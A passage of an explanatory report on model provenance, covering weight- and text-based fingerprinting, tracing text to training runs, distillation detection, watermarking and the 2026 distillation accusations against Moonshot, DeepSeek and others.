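MET's results for role-playing system prompts closely fit this explanation. With these prompts, MET detected an average of 54% of related pairs at false-positive rates up to 5%. The suspect has exactly the source's weights in 14 of the 26 related pairs, which is also 54%. The other 12 pairs compare an instruction-tuned model with its pretrained parent, and MET probably missed nearly all of them.

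The text methods also did worse with pretrained sources in general. MET's AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.658 for pretrained sources and from 0.687 to 0.834 for instruction-tuned ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models give more random and varied answers.

The benchmark in *Stemma* never compares a model with itself, and its main experiment includes no unchanged copies. ZeroPrint detected 19% of related pairs on this benchmark. Methods like this may help show that a service runs a known model behind a new system prompt, but an auditor learns very little from a negative result about whether the service runs a fine-tune.

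Tests on written answers can come closer to the performance of tests on weights if they use the source's weights. Yang and colleagues' method scores the suspect's replies under the source and several reference models. They compared it with other methods on six sources, at a 3% false-positive rate. HuRef, a test on weights, detected 89–92% of derivatives, depending on the source. Yang and colleagues' method came close to or exceeded HuRef's rate for every source except Llama 3.1-8B. LLMmap, MET, SEF and ZeroPrint, which require only text from both models, detected between 33% and 76%.

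Stemma may also narrow the gap with weight-based methods, but Zhang and colleagues compared it only with other text-based methods. Four of their seven lineages also appear in LeaFBench, so a direct comparison would be easy.

### Why behaviour is weaker evidence

A model's behaviour depends mostly on what it learned, so models that different developers train on similar data tend to behave similarly. The order of a model's hidden units does not depend on the data.

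Zhu and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on the same pairs of Llama models. The original LLaMA-7B was closer to Llama 2-7B in next-token probabilities than four of Llama 2's derivatives were, so no threshold on output similarity could include those four and exclude LLaMA. The exact test on the weights separated all four from LLaMA.

Zhu and colleagues had the exact probabilities, so random variation between replies does not explain this result. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the same pattern with Pythia-1.4b and its separately trained sibling.

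Developers also fine-tune models to change what the models write. A short round of training can alter a model's tone, format and typical answers while changing its weights very little. An operator can get a similar effect with a system prompt, without changing the weights.

Text methods have an advantage against a copier who rewrites a model's weights without changing its outputs. Such a rewrite defeats both HuRef and the exact test, but it cannot affect a score that depends only on the outputs. LeaFBench includes no models rewritten this way, so its results for HuRef apply to ordinary derivatives, not disguised ones.

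### Nemotron and Qwen

In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether weight-based and behavioural fingerprints reflect the documented origins of NVIDIA's Nemotron language models. NVIDIA made some of these models from Alibaba's Qwen models and others from Meta's Llama models, and trained the rest from its own base weights.

Chang and colleagues work for Cisco and VAIL and were testing their own companies' tools. Cisco publishes the Model Provenance Kit, which averages five similarity scores calculated from the weights. VAIL's tool runs fixed input tokens through a model, makes a linear approximation of the relation between input and logits, and compares the sizes of the approximation's eigenvalues. Chang and colleagues call VAIL's fingerprint behavioural, but it requires logits, so an auditor could not compute it from a chat service's written answers.

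For each Nemotron model, they listed the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. Each list had 15 models if it came from Cisco's catalogue of 184, and 100 if it came from VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. The table shows the average share of Qwen models in these lists, with the number of Nemotron models in brackets.

| Origin of the Nemotron model's weights | Cisco, from weights | VAIL, from logits |
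|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22) | 28.1% (27) |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% (9) | 20.4% (10) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6) | 3.9% (9) |
| Share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the documented order. To test whether this could have happened by chance, Chang and colleagues shuffled the shares among the Nemotron models 100,000 times. The p-values were 0.00001 for Cisco's method and 0.00002 for VAIL's. They acknowledge that several of the models belong to the same development series, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

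The two methods differed most on the models that NVIDIA trained from its own weights. These models had about as many Qwen neighbours as expected from the catalogue when compared by weights, but noticeably more when compared by logits. NVIDIA has documented its use of Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave more like Qwen without shared weights. Chang and colleagues mention training data as one possible explanation, but could not rule out differences between the catalogues or between the fingerprints, or random variation.

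The averages also hide a large overlap between individual models. With Cisco's method, the share of Qwen neighbours ranged from 7% to 33% both for the models made from Qwen and for those made from NVIDIA's own weights. With VAIL's method, it ranged from 0% to 54% for the models made from Qwen and from 1% to 38% for the others. An auditor could not use this share to decide where a particular model came from.

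This is partly a weakness of counting neighbours rather than of comparing weights. A Nemotron model made from Qwen may be closest to other Nemotron models made from Qwen, which count as NVIDIA models. In a dispute over one suspect model, comparing it directly with its alleged parent would be more informative.

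## Can text alone, from unknown prompts, be traced to a training run?

An auditor can sometimes trace text to a training run without knowing the prompts, but this takes either a very large amount of text or the ability to repeat part of the training. Suppose a social media account posts political comments around the clock, and Company A suspects that a derivative of its model writes them. Company A has only the posts. It has no token probabilities from the suspected model, and it cannot send the account chosen prompts, which the fingerprinting methods for written answers require.

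Kuditipudi and colleagues developed two tests for this situation. Like their test on token probabilities, both use A's training transcript and rely on models memorizing the most recent training examples best. Human writing and text from unrelated models are independent of the order in which A shuffled its data, so the auditor needs no samples of either for comparison. A low p-value is evidence that a derivative of A generated at least some of the posts, but a person could still be running the account and pasting in a chatbot's answers.

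### Counting overlaps with the training data

Language models sometimes repeat phrases from their training data, and they repeat recent ones more often. The first test has four steps.

1. Split the transcript into batches, in the order in which the source saw them, and build an index of the phrases in each batch.
2. Look up each run of eight tokens from the suspect text in the index. If there is no match, shorten the run until there is one.
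3. Count the matches in each batch.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the counts and the order of the batches, and convert it to a p-value.

Suppose there are only five batches, with 3, 5, 4, 6 and 8 matches. The correlation is 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation at least this high, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on Pythia-6.9b-deduped, using the first 100,000 batches of its training data. They treated the checkpoint at step 100,000 as the source and later checkpoints from the same run as derivatives. Each model generated short continuations of openings from the Pile, the dataset it was trained on. The table shows the median p-value over ten trials.

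| Tokens of text | Unmodified source | After 10,000 more steps | After 43,000 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 0.025 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 3.2 million | 0.022 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 6.4 million | 0.0020 | 0.093 | 0.42 |
| 12.8 million | 0.00063 | 0.069 | 0.43 |
| 19.2 million | 0.00026 | 0.044 | 0.29 |

With 640,000 tokens, the median p-value for the unmodified source was 0.30, not far from the 0.5 that unrelated text would give. Kuditipudi and colleagues say in their summary that high power requires several hundred thousand tokens, but these results suggest that it requires well over a million. Even with 1.28 million tokens, about a quarter of the trials gave p-values above 0.05. An account that publishes 20 posts a day, each 50 tokens long, would take three and a half years to write 1.28 million tokens.

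More text also helps less than it would if the only noise came from the sample of text. In that case, going from 1.28 million to 19.2 million tokens, a factor of 15, would make the test statistic about 3.9 times as large. The median p-values imply that it grew only about 1.8 times. The remaining noise probably comes from the batches, since some contain more common phrases than others, and adding posts cannot average that out. The index covered only 18.75% of the phrases in the training data, so a fuller one might reduce this noise.

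The last column of the table shows no clear sign of the source, even with 19.2 million tokens. The extra 43,000 steps amount to about 90 billion tokens of training, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses, so a typical derivative might be easier to detect. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not run the overlap test on ordinary fine-tunes because of the cost. But a real account could be harder to trace than the text in this experiment, because its posts would not continue passages from the training collection and its operator might use a low temperature. In some of the experiments, a low temperature made the text less varied and greatly weakened the test.

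Kuditipudi and colleagues consider the overlap test infeasible for short texts such as individual posts. They suggest using it to estimate how much of a platform's text comes from derivatives of a model. A platform has plenty of text, but most of it would come from other writers. If a tenth came from derivatives, the correlation would be roughly a tenth as strong, and the auditor would need at least a hundred times as many tokens to detect it.

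### Repeating the end of the training run

The second test needs far less text. The auditor takes a checkpoint from near the end of the source's training, reshuffles the remaining data and finishes the training. Repeating this produces several copies that differ from the source only in the order of their final training data. A derivative's text should be more probable under the source than under the copies. If the text is independent of the source's data order, it has no tendency to be more probable under the source.

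This comparison works without the prompts because none of the models is given them, and their absence makes the text less predictable for the source and the copies by almost the same amount. Comparing against the copies also corrects almost perfectly for how predictable the text is, which is not possible with the source's logprobs alone.

Suppose the source gives the posts an average logprob of −2.900 per token, and five copies give −2.912, −2.915, −2.910, −2.914 and −2.909. The source ranks first among the six models, so the exact p-value is 1/6. Getting an exact p-value of 0.001 would take 999 copies. Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this by calculating how far the source lies above the average copy, in standard deviations:

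*z* = (source's logprob − mean of the copies) / standard deviation of the copies

In the example *z* is 4.7. Five copies give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Allowing for that with a *t*-distribution gives a p-value of about 0.006, compared with about 0.000001 if the score followed a normal distribution.

Most of the experiments used a model with about 3 million parameters, trained on 500,000 documents from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Repeating the last 2% of its training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text, or about six posts. As a check, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested text from a separately trained copy of the model. The approximate p-values were, if anything, too high, so the normal approximation did not cause false positives in that test.

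The test lost power, even with 32,000 tokens of text, after the suspect was fine-tuned on further stories equal to 1% of the source's training data. Repeating a longer part of the run made the test more robust, as did fine-tuning the source and all the copies on the suspect text before comparing them, although the second method needed much more text to help. It is unclear how the 1% figure carries over to large models. It equals 5,000 stories for the small model but would be roughly 50 billion tokens for OLMo 2, far more than most fine-tuning uses.

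### The OLMo 2 result

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on a larger model without retraining, because the Allen Institute had already trained three versions of the final stage of OLMo 2, each on a different shuffle of the same 50 billion tokens. They generated text from one version and used the other two as the copies. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.00625 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.00144 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

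These p-values are poor approximations because there are only two copies. If the models' logprobs vary normally, the two medians become about 0.15 and 0.12 under a *t*-distribution. The exact p-value, based on rank, could not be below 1/3. The results for shorter texts point to the same problem. About a quarter of the trials with the larger model gave p-values of around 10⁻⁵ from a single passage of 32 tokens. When two copies happen to agree closely, their standard deviation is tiny, so even a small difference from the source looks very large.

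In most trials the text was still more probable under the version that wrote it, so the effect is probably real. With ten copies instead of two, the larger model's median score would give a p-value of about 0.01, which would be useful evidence from 13 short posts.

### Tokens or retraining

Making those ten copies would be expensive. Training usually takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so repeating 50 billion tokens of training for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations. An A100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 4,700 hours for each copy. At $2 an hour, ten copies would cost roughly $94,000, but the developer could reuse them for every suspicious account, which would lower the cost per case.

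The overlap test needs no retraining. Kuditipudi and colleagues' index was 258 gigabytes, and checking 12.8 million tokens against it took about a minute. For Company A, the choice depends mostly on how much the account has written. A few hundred posts are far too little text for the overlap test, so A would have to pay for retraining or drop the case. An outside auditor has even fewer options, because retraining requires a late checkpoint as well as the training data, and few developers publish both.

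### Scoring the text under known models

Without a transcript, an auditor can attribute the text to whichever of several known models gives it the highest probability, measured as the lowest average negative logprob per token. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, prove a limit on this method's chance of error that shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer.

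In one version of the test, very low probabilities count as if they were equal to a floor τ, with a correction for the resulting bias. This stops a few very unlikely tokens from dominating the score. With one rival model, the probability of error is at most

exp(−*N d*² / 2*L*²)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *L* is ln(1/τ), and *d* is the smallest average difference between the rival's expected score and the true model's. The table shows how many tokens would guarantee an error rate of at most 1% when τ = 0.001.

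| Difference per token, *d* | Tokens needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 44,000 |
| 0.04 | 275,000 |

A difference of 0.04 is plausible for a model and a light fine-tune of it, so the guarantee is of little use for closely related models unless the text is very long. The guarantee is even weaker for the main version of the test, which has no floor. If no possible token has a probability below one in a million, a difference of 0.5 would require about 1.1 million tokens.

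In practice the test needs much less text than these bounds suggest. Radvand and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and a Qwen model write 300-token continuations of news articles and Wikipedia passages. The test wrongly attributed text to a given model at most 2% of the time. It missed at most 4% of a model's own texts, except for Llama 3, where it missed 14% of the news continuations and 10% of the Wikipedia ones. Llama 3's closest competitor was Llama 2, from the same developer.

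They also prove that, for two simple models that draw every token independently from fixed probabilities, the two error rates of any test must add up to at least ½ exp(−*ND*), where *N* is the number of tokens and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models per token. If *D* is 0.04, no test can keep both error rates at 1% with fewer than about 80 tokens. The gap between 80 and 275,000 tokens leaves a lot of room for better guarantees.

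Company A's case does not fit the assumptions behind these guarantees. They require that the auditor know the prompt, because the probabilities depend on it, and that the model that generated the text be among the candidates. If a fine-tune of A's model generated the posts and only the original is a candidate, the test may still pick the original as the closest match, but the error bound no longer applies.

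A second test by Radvand and colleagues needs no list and checks only whether one particular model wrote the text. It compares the text's average negative logprob with the model's entropy, which is the value the model's own text should have on average. If the two are close, the test attributes the text to that model. The test is unsuited to checking provenance because it could correctly show that A's model did not write the posts even though a derivative did.

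### Recognising a family

Other methods learn what each family of models tends to write. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, which adapts a version of an ordinary language model to text from each family. ATLAS then compares the probability of a new text under these versions token by token, limiting the influence of any single token. It chooses among GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

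ATLAS identified the right model family for 99.7% of texts of roughly 90 to 220 words when the subject areas and model versions matched its training data. Accuracy fell to 84.3% for model versions absent from that data, and to 74.3% when the subject area was new as well. The 74.3% figure is the closest to what Company A could expect, because a derivative that writes political posts differs from the training data in both respects.

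ATLAS must also choose one of the five families, even if a person or another developer's model wrote the text. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), another paper on recognising models by their text, also evaluates its method on a closed set of candidates, and acknowledges that real cases may involve unknown models and human editing.

Text from a fine-tuned model keeps some of its parent's patterns. In *PhantomHunter*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral models on scientific abstracts. They scored each model's text under all the models and used cosine similarity to compare the resulting lists of token probabilities. For two of the Mistral fine-tunes, the similarity was 0.95 and 0.96 with the original Mistral, and at most 0.92 with any model outside the family.

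Shi and colleagues call this a clear "family trait", but their Gemma results do not fit. Text from the three Gemma fine-tunes had similarities of 0.89 to 0.92 with the original Gemma and 0.92 to 0.94 with the Mistral models. An auditor who picked the most similar base model would have named the wrong parent for all three. PhantomHunter itself feeds the probabilities into a trained classifier, which may pick up subtler patterns. Its headline F1 scores of over 96% (F1 combines precision and recall) measure how well it tells AI text from human text, not how well it identifies the parent.

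### Can some models never be told apart?

*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) argues that text alone often cannot identify its source, however much of it an investigator collects. The paper uses a framework that E. M. Gold introduced in 1967 to study how learners identify a language. In this framework, an investigator sees an endless sequence of texts that includes everything the model can write, and must eventually settle on the right model, whatever order the texts come in.

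In the simplest example, two models write only strings of the letter x. Both can write a string of any length, but with different probabilities. The first model writes x 37.5% of the time and xx equally often. The second writes x 62.5% of the time and xx 12.5% of the time. An adversary can show the investigator x, then xx, then xxx and so on, whichever model is the source, so the investigator cannot tell which one it is, no matter how many strings they see.

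Like this pair, real language models at temperature 1 give almost every possible text some probability, so an auditor can rarely rule out a model by showing that it could not have written a given text. But an account's posts are normally samples from the model, and the frequencies in a sample are evidence of which model produced it. In the example, the first model writes strings of odd length half of the time, and the second does so five times in six. An auditor with 50 random strings from one of the models could choose the second if at least 35 had odd length and the first otherwise, and would be wrong less than 1% of the time whichever model wrote them.

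Cebrian and colleagues concede that random sampling could reveal such differences. They still call unlimited data the most favourable setting for an investigator and conclude that attribution must also fail with less data. That does not follow, because the adversary's ordering removes exactly the information that a small random sample would contain.

An operator could imitate the adversary to some extent by choosing what to post. If the operator ran the first model and posted every odd-length string but only one in five of the others, the posts would match the second model's frequencies exactly. With full-length posts, the operator would have to discard nearly everything the model wrote and would need the other model's probabilities. Anyone who could compute those could run the other model instead. Rewriting the posts is a more practical way to hide their origin, and it would break up the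 phrases that the overlap test relies on.

The argument is stronger when the set of possible models is unlimited. A developer can fine-tune a base model to produce any finite collection of texts, so whatever an account has posted, some fine-tuned version could have written exactly that and nothing else. The investigator can therefore never be sure whether the base model or one of these versions wrote the posts. This often doesn't matter for a provenance check, because Company A wants to know whether the author descends from its model, and the answer is the same for all of these versions.

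This also makes the number of suspects less of a problem. Cebrian and colleagues counted 359 language models and 112 datasets up to January 2025. If developers could fine-tune each open model on any one of the datasets, they could produce more than 30,000 models, and that number has doubled about every six months. Most of these would be derivatives of the same few hundred models, and an auditor testing for descent from one source does not have to tell them apart.

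In a single case, too, the main obstacle is access to the models rather than computing power. Many known models are closed, so an outside auditor could not score the text under them. By Cebrian and colleagues' optimistic estimate, the Frontier supercomputer could score a text of 100,000 tokens under every known model in about 1.3 seconds.

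## Can any level of access show that a model was trained on another's outputs?

An auditor can sometimes show that one model learned from another's outputs, but having the suspect's weights does not guarantee an answer. In distillation, a developer collects answers from one model (the teacher) and trains another (the student) on them. The student starts from its own random weights or a third model's, so the exact weights test correctly finds student and teacher independent, and any trace of the teacher is in the student's predictions.

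A model can therefore start from one model's weights and be trained on another's outputs. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from its own R1 model. A weights test would link the result to Qwen but not to R1.

An auditor with the student's weights can compute the probability the student gives to any text, but scoring access provides the same probabilities. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) studies image models whose weights are public, but its method still identifies the teacher by comparing the models' outputs. The auditor's level of access to the teacher matters more than having the student's weights.

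### Finding the teacher among several candidates

The simplest approach is to check which candidate writes most like the student, or which one gives the student's text the highest probability. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) reports that neither comparison reliably identifies the teacher.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from measuring the probability the student assigns to the candidate teachers' text, then correcting for how well a reference model already predicts that text. The reference model is an earlier version of the student, ideally from before it was trained on any candidate's text. The method has four steps.

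1. Give the same prompts to every candidate teacher and record the answers, including any written reasoning.
2. Compute the student's loss on each answer (the average negative logprob per token).
3. Compute the reference model's loss on the same answer and subtract the student's loss from it.
4. Average these improvements for each candidate. The one with the largest average is the most likely teacher.

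A made-up example shows why the subtraction matters.

| Candidate | Reference's loss | Student's loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The student predicts B's answers best, but so did the reference, because B writes simple text. Training improved the student's predictions most for A.

In their main experiment, Rawat and colleagues trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, each on about 1,000 answers from one of three teacher models. They kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics, then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates, using prompts from a different collection. The table shows how often three of the methods were right.

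| Method | Taught by Llama 3.3 70B | Taught by Qwen3-8B | Taught by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning of the answers | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Student's loss alone | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Student's loss compared with the reference's | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In one series of checkpoints, the method identified the right teacher after the student had been trained on only 32 answers. From ten candidates, including Claude and OpenAI's o1 and o3, it also identified R1 as the teacher of all seven public models that developers had trained on R1's answers.

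These results depend heavily on having the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method got none of the seven right. Many commercial services hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, so the teacher's owner can collect the text that the method needs, but an outside auditor often cannot.

The reference model also has to be a good match. The method failed completely for a student made from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2-3B and taught by GPT-OSS-120B when the reference was the version without instruction tuning. The method also identified Llama 3.3 as the teacher of only two out of four students when a special prompt had changed its writing style during distillation. Showing the candidate teachers some of the student's answers beforehand raised this to three.

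Some p-values were as low as 4 × 10⁻¹²¹, the probability of ranking first among four candidates on all 200 prompts by luck. Like the test that compares models' next tokens, this one treats only the choice of prompts as random, so a low p-value does not rule out explanations for the teacher's lead other than training on its outputs.

### When the teacher may not be on the list

In a real dispute, the auditor doesn't know whether any of the candidates taught the suspect. Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the margin between the two highest average improvements (0.15 in the example above). They report distillation only if the margin is significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of prompts and both sets point to the same teacher.

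The researchers set the threshold using student models whose teachers were known, then tested it on other students. To measure false positives, they removed the true teacher from the list of candidates and counted how often the method identified another candidate as the teacher.

| Students tested | Teacher on the list: detected | Teacher removed: wrong accusation |
|---|---|---|
| New students of teachers used to set the threshold | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
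| Students of a teacher not used to set the threshold | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Public models taught by R1, threshold set on the others | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Nearly all the misses were students of Llama 3.3, which writes no separate reasoning and left a much fainter trace. The five wrong accusations matter more, because an auditor who tests a new teacher using a threshold set on older ones faces the conditions in the second row, where about a quarter of the accusations against a substitute teacher were wrongly accepted. The teacher's owner could reduce this risk by training a few students on the teacher's answers and using them to set the threshold.

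Every model in this experiment had a teacher, including in the tests where Rawat and colleagues left the teacher off the list. The wrong-accusation rates may therefore not apply to a developer who collected no answers from any model and trained only on public web pages.

### Other models' text on the web

Such a developer's model will still have learned from other models, because people have posted a great deal of AI-written text online. A model that introduces itself as Claude may have learned to do so from published conversations, or its developer might have used a public dataset of Claude's answers that somebody else collected. In both cases the model learned from Claude's text without its developer having to query Claude.

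OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual characters outside the basic English set more often than other models do. Rawat and colleagues replaced these characters in o1's answers with plain codes and measured how much of the student's improvement over its reference disappeared. For four students trained on o1's text, the loss rose by 0.057 to 0.073. It also rose significantly, by 0.007 to 0.037, for three of the nine control models, all from Google's Gemma 3 family. It did not rise significantly for the two Gemma 2 models, which Google released before o1 came out. Gemma 3 may have learned from o1's text on the web, but the experiment cannot separate this from other differences between the two generations.

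Comparing the student with a reference model removes the influence of web text only if both were trained on about the same amount of it. Researchers who train the student themselves can easily meet this condition by using the same model just before distillation as the reference. In public cases, the nearest earlier model may be a year older, from when the web contained less AI-written text.

When Rawat and colleagues tested DeepSeek's R1, they had to use the older and much smaller DeepSeek-MoE-16B as the reference. The same replacement of characters raised the loss by 0.937, about 13 times the largest rise among the students they had trained on o1's text. They suggest that this may reflect o1's influence, but the figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two DeepSeek models. One of the researchers also works for OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation.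 The team calls its results on such cases preliminary.

Two models that learned from the same teacher can easily look like teacher and student, so these results call for caution. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the two highest-ranking teachers were DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which at face value would mean that OpenAI had distilled its Chinese competitors' models. The only earlier OpenAI model they could use as a reference was the very old GPT-2 XL. They point out that R1 and QwQ may have learned from OpenAI's o1, which is also a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS.

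### Marking the teacher's outputs in advance

The teacher's owner can avoid some of these problems by putting a secret random pattern into the teacher's outputs. A model that never learned from those outputs should match the pattern only by chance, however similar it is to the teacher in other ways. The owner can then calculate a p-value based on the random choice of pattern, much as the weights test bases its p-value on a random choice.

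A watermark is a pattern of this kind. In a common design, a secret key selects half the vocabulary at each position, and the teacher samples tokens from that half slightly more often. A student trained on the teacher's text may learn the same bias. Suppose an auditor with the key checks 10,000 tokens of a suspect model's text and finds 5,200 from the favoured halves instead of the expected 5,000. If the tokens are independent, this is four standard errors above chance, with a p-value of about 0.00003.

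Rawat and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Sander and colleagues that describes models trained on watermarked text as "radioactive", and later research showing that further training can often weaken or remove the watermark's trace. Watermarking can help detect training only on outputs that the teacher produced after its owner added the watermark.

The 2026 forum post *How To Catch a Distilled Model* proposes a pattern tied to the teacher's hidden units. The owner selects units (32 in the post's example) that are each active in 1% to 50% of contexts. For each unit, the owner uses a secret key to pick 256 tokens and to set whether each token should become more or less likely when the unit is active. The owner then fine-tunes the teacher to make these small shifts, penalizing other changes to its predictions.

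To check a suspect model, the auditor compares its token probabilities in contexts that activate a unit with those in contexts that activate none. The score measures how well the differences fit the secret key. The auditor also scores 1,000 random keys in the same way to see what scores to expect by chance. This requires far more probabilities than commercial services normally return, so in practice the auditor would need scoring access or the suspect model's weights.

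The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-1.5B as the student. When the student learned from the teacher's full token probabilities, it passed the post's threshold for detection, and the other suspect models did not. When it learned from the teacher's text alone, the result was 2.27 standard deviations above the random keys, with a p-value of 0.012. Subtracting the unmarked teacher's behaviour raised the p-value to 0.035. Both p-values are below 0.05, but neither met the post's stricter threshold.

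The weaker result is more relevant because a company that distils a commercial chat model usually gets only text. The two Qwen models also belong to the same family, so the experiment does not show whether the pattern would appear in a student of a different design.

### Usage records

Most of the public accusations of 2026 rest on evidence about who queried a model, rather than on tests of the model allegedly trained on its answers. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training.

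| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Records like these can be strong evidence of who sent the requests, which no test on a model can show, but they are less direct evidence of training. Anthropic inferred the purpose from the prompts, which were repetitive, narrowly focused and often asked Claude to write out its reasoning. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A company that only wanted to compare its product with Claude would be unlikely to need 13 million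 exchanges.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are weaker evidence of training if judged by number alone. Some could have been used for evaluation, but training on even a small fraction would be enough to affect a model. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the student models in Rawat and colleagues' study, improved from 40% to 53% on a mathematics test after training on about 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS-120B.

An outside auditor can't check any of this without Anthropic's records. Anthropic says industry partners confirmed some of its findings, but it published no data that others could examine. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the accused companies and argued in the same post for export controls on chips.

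Other American companies have made similar accusations. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google described a campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and that OpenAI sent Congress a memo about DeepSeek. The law and policy site Just Security quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models".

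In September, Anthropic further alleged that operators linked to Alibaba were behind more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to a news report carried by the American broadcaster WDEZ. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. The training would be hard to prove from usage records alone, because the requests would look much the same if the companies had only shown Claude's replies to their customers.

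### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026) reports that he also alleged Moonshot had built an internal platform to avoid detection by switching between ways of accessing American models. He did not say where the information came from. Testing K3 could hardly reveal an internal platform, so he was probably relying on intelligence or on companies' records.

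*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several AI experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and objected that it came without evidence. Kratsios had indeed published none. Some also argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, which is relevant to whether distillation is theft but not to whether it happened. Others pointed to K3's technical innovations, but a developer can invent a new design and still train the model on another model's answers.

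Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, because training such a large model from scratch takes far longer. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers in a final round of fine-tuning, which can take days. The argument also assumes that Moonshot had no access to Fable 5 before 1 July.

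In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, and accused five other Chinese companies of similar campaigns. Their entries on Moonshot and DeepSeek list the models queried and the skills copied, but include no account records or tests of the finished models.

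The entry on DeepSeek also conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used the two models for later versions of V3, but not in the period given. This error does not refute the wider accusation, but it makes the lack of published evidence matter more.

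On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot too (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It said it had stopped a coordinated campaign against its reasoning models and linked a core group of the activity to Moonshot. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, it offered no hard evidence for that link. The claim seems to rest on the company's records of its own service, as Anthropic's did in February.

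With K3's weights, researchers could apply Rawat and colleagues' method, using an earlier Kimi model as the reference. But they would also need Fable 5's full reasoning. The method assumes a single teacher, whereas the agencies list 18 models that Moonshot allegedly used, including GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

### Linking the records to the finished model

A company that keeps its model's replies could use them for a more convincing test. For each prompt from a suspicious account, the company would sample a fresh reply from the same model with the same settings. If the suspect model was never trained on the recorded replies, it should give the recorded reply the higher probability half the time.

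Even a slight preference would be decisive over many exchanges. If the suspect preferred the recorded reply for 51,000 of 100,000 prompts, the result would be 6.3 standard errors above chance, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. Training on web text would not explain the preference unless someone had posted those particular replies. The test needs scoring access to the suspect, which anyone has once its weights are public.

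It could still miss real distillation if the developer rewrote the replies before training or used only a few of them. A dishonest accuser could also generate several replies to each prompt and present the one to which the suspect assigns the highest probability as the recorded reply. The auditor would therefore need proof that the records existed before the accuser could query the suspect, such as a dated copy held by a third party.

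A watermark could make the same connection if the company put it only in replies to suspicious accounts, with a different key for each account. If a student model later showed the pattern of one key, the company would know which account's replies had reached the student. The agencies already recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers, though to make the replies less useful for training.

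## Can an auditor get the strength of a weights test without holding the weights?

An auditor can get the strength of a weights test without holding the weights if someone runs the test where the weights are stored and gives the auditor good reason to believe the result. Startup B may refuse to hand over its weights, and Company A may refuse to hand over its training data, because either could help a competitor. Even if B hands over weights, they may not be the ones its public service runs.

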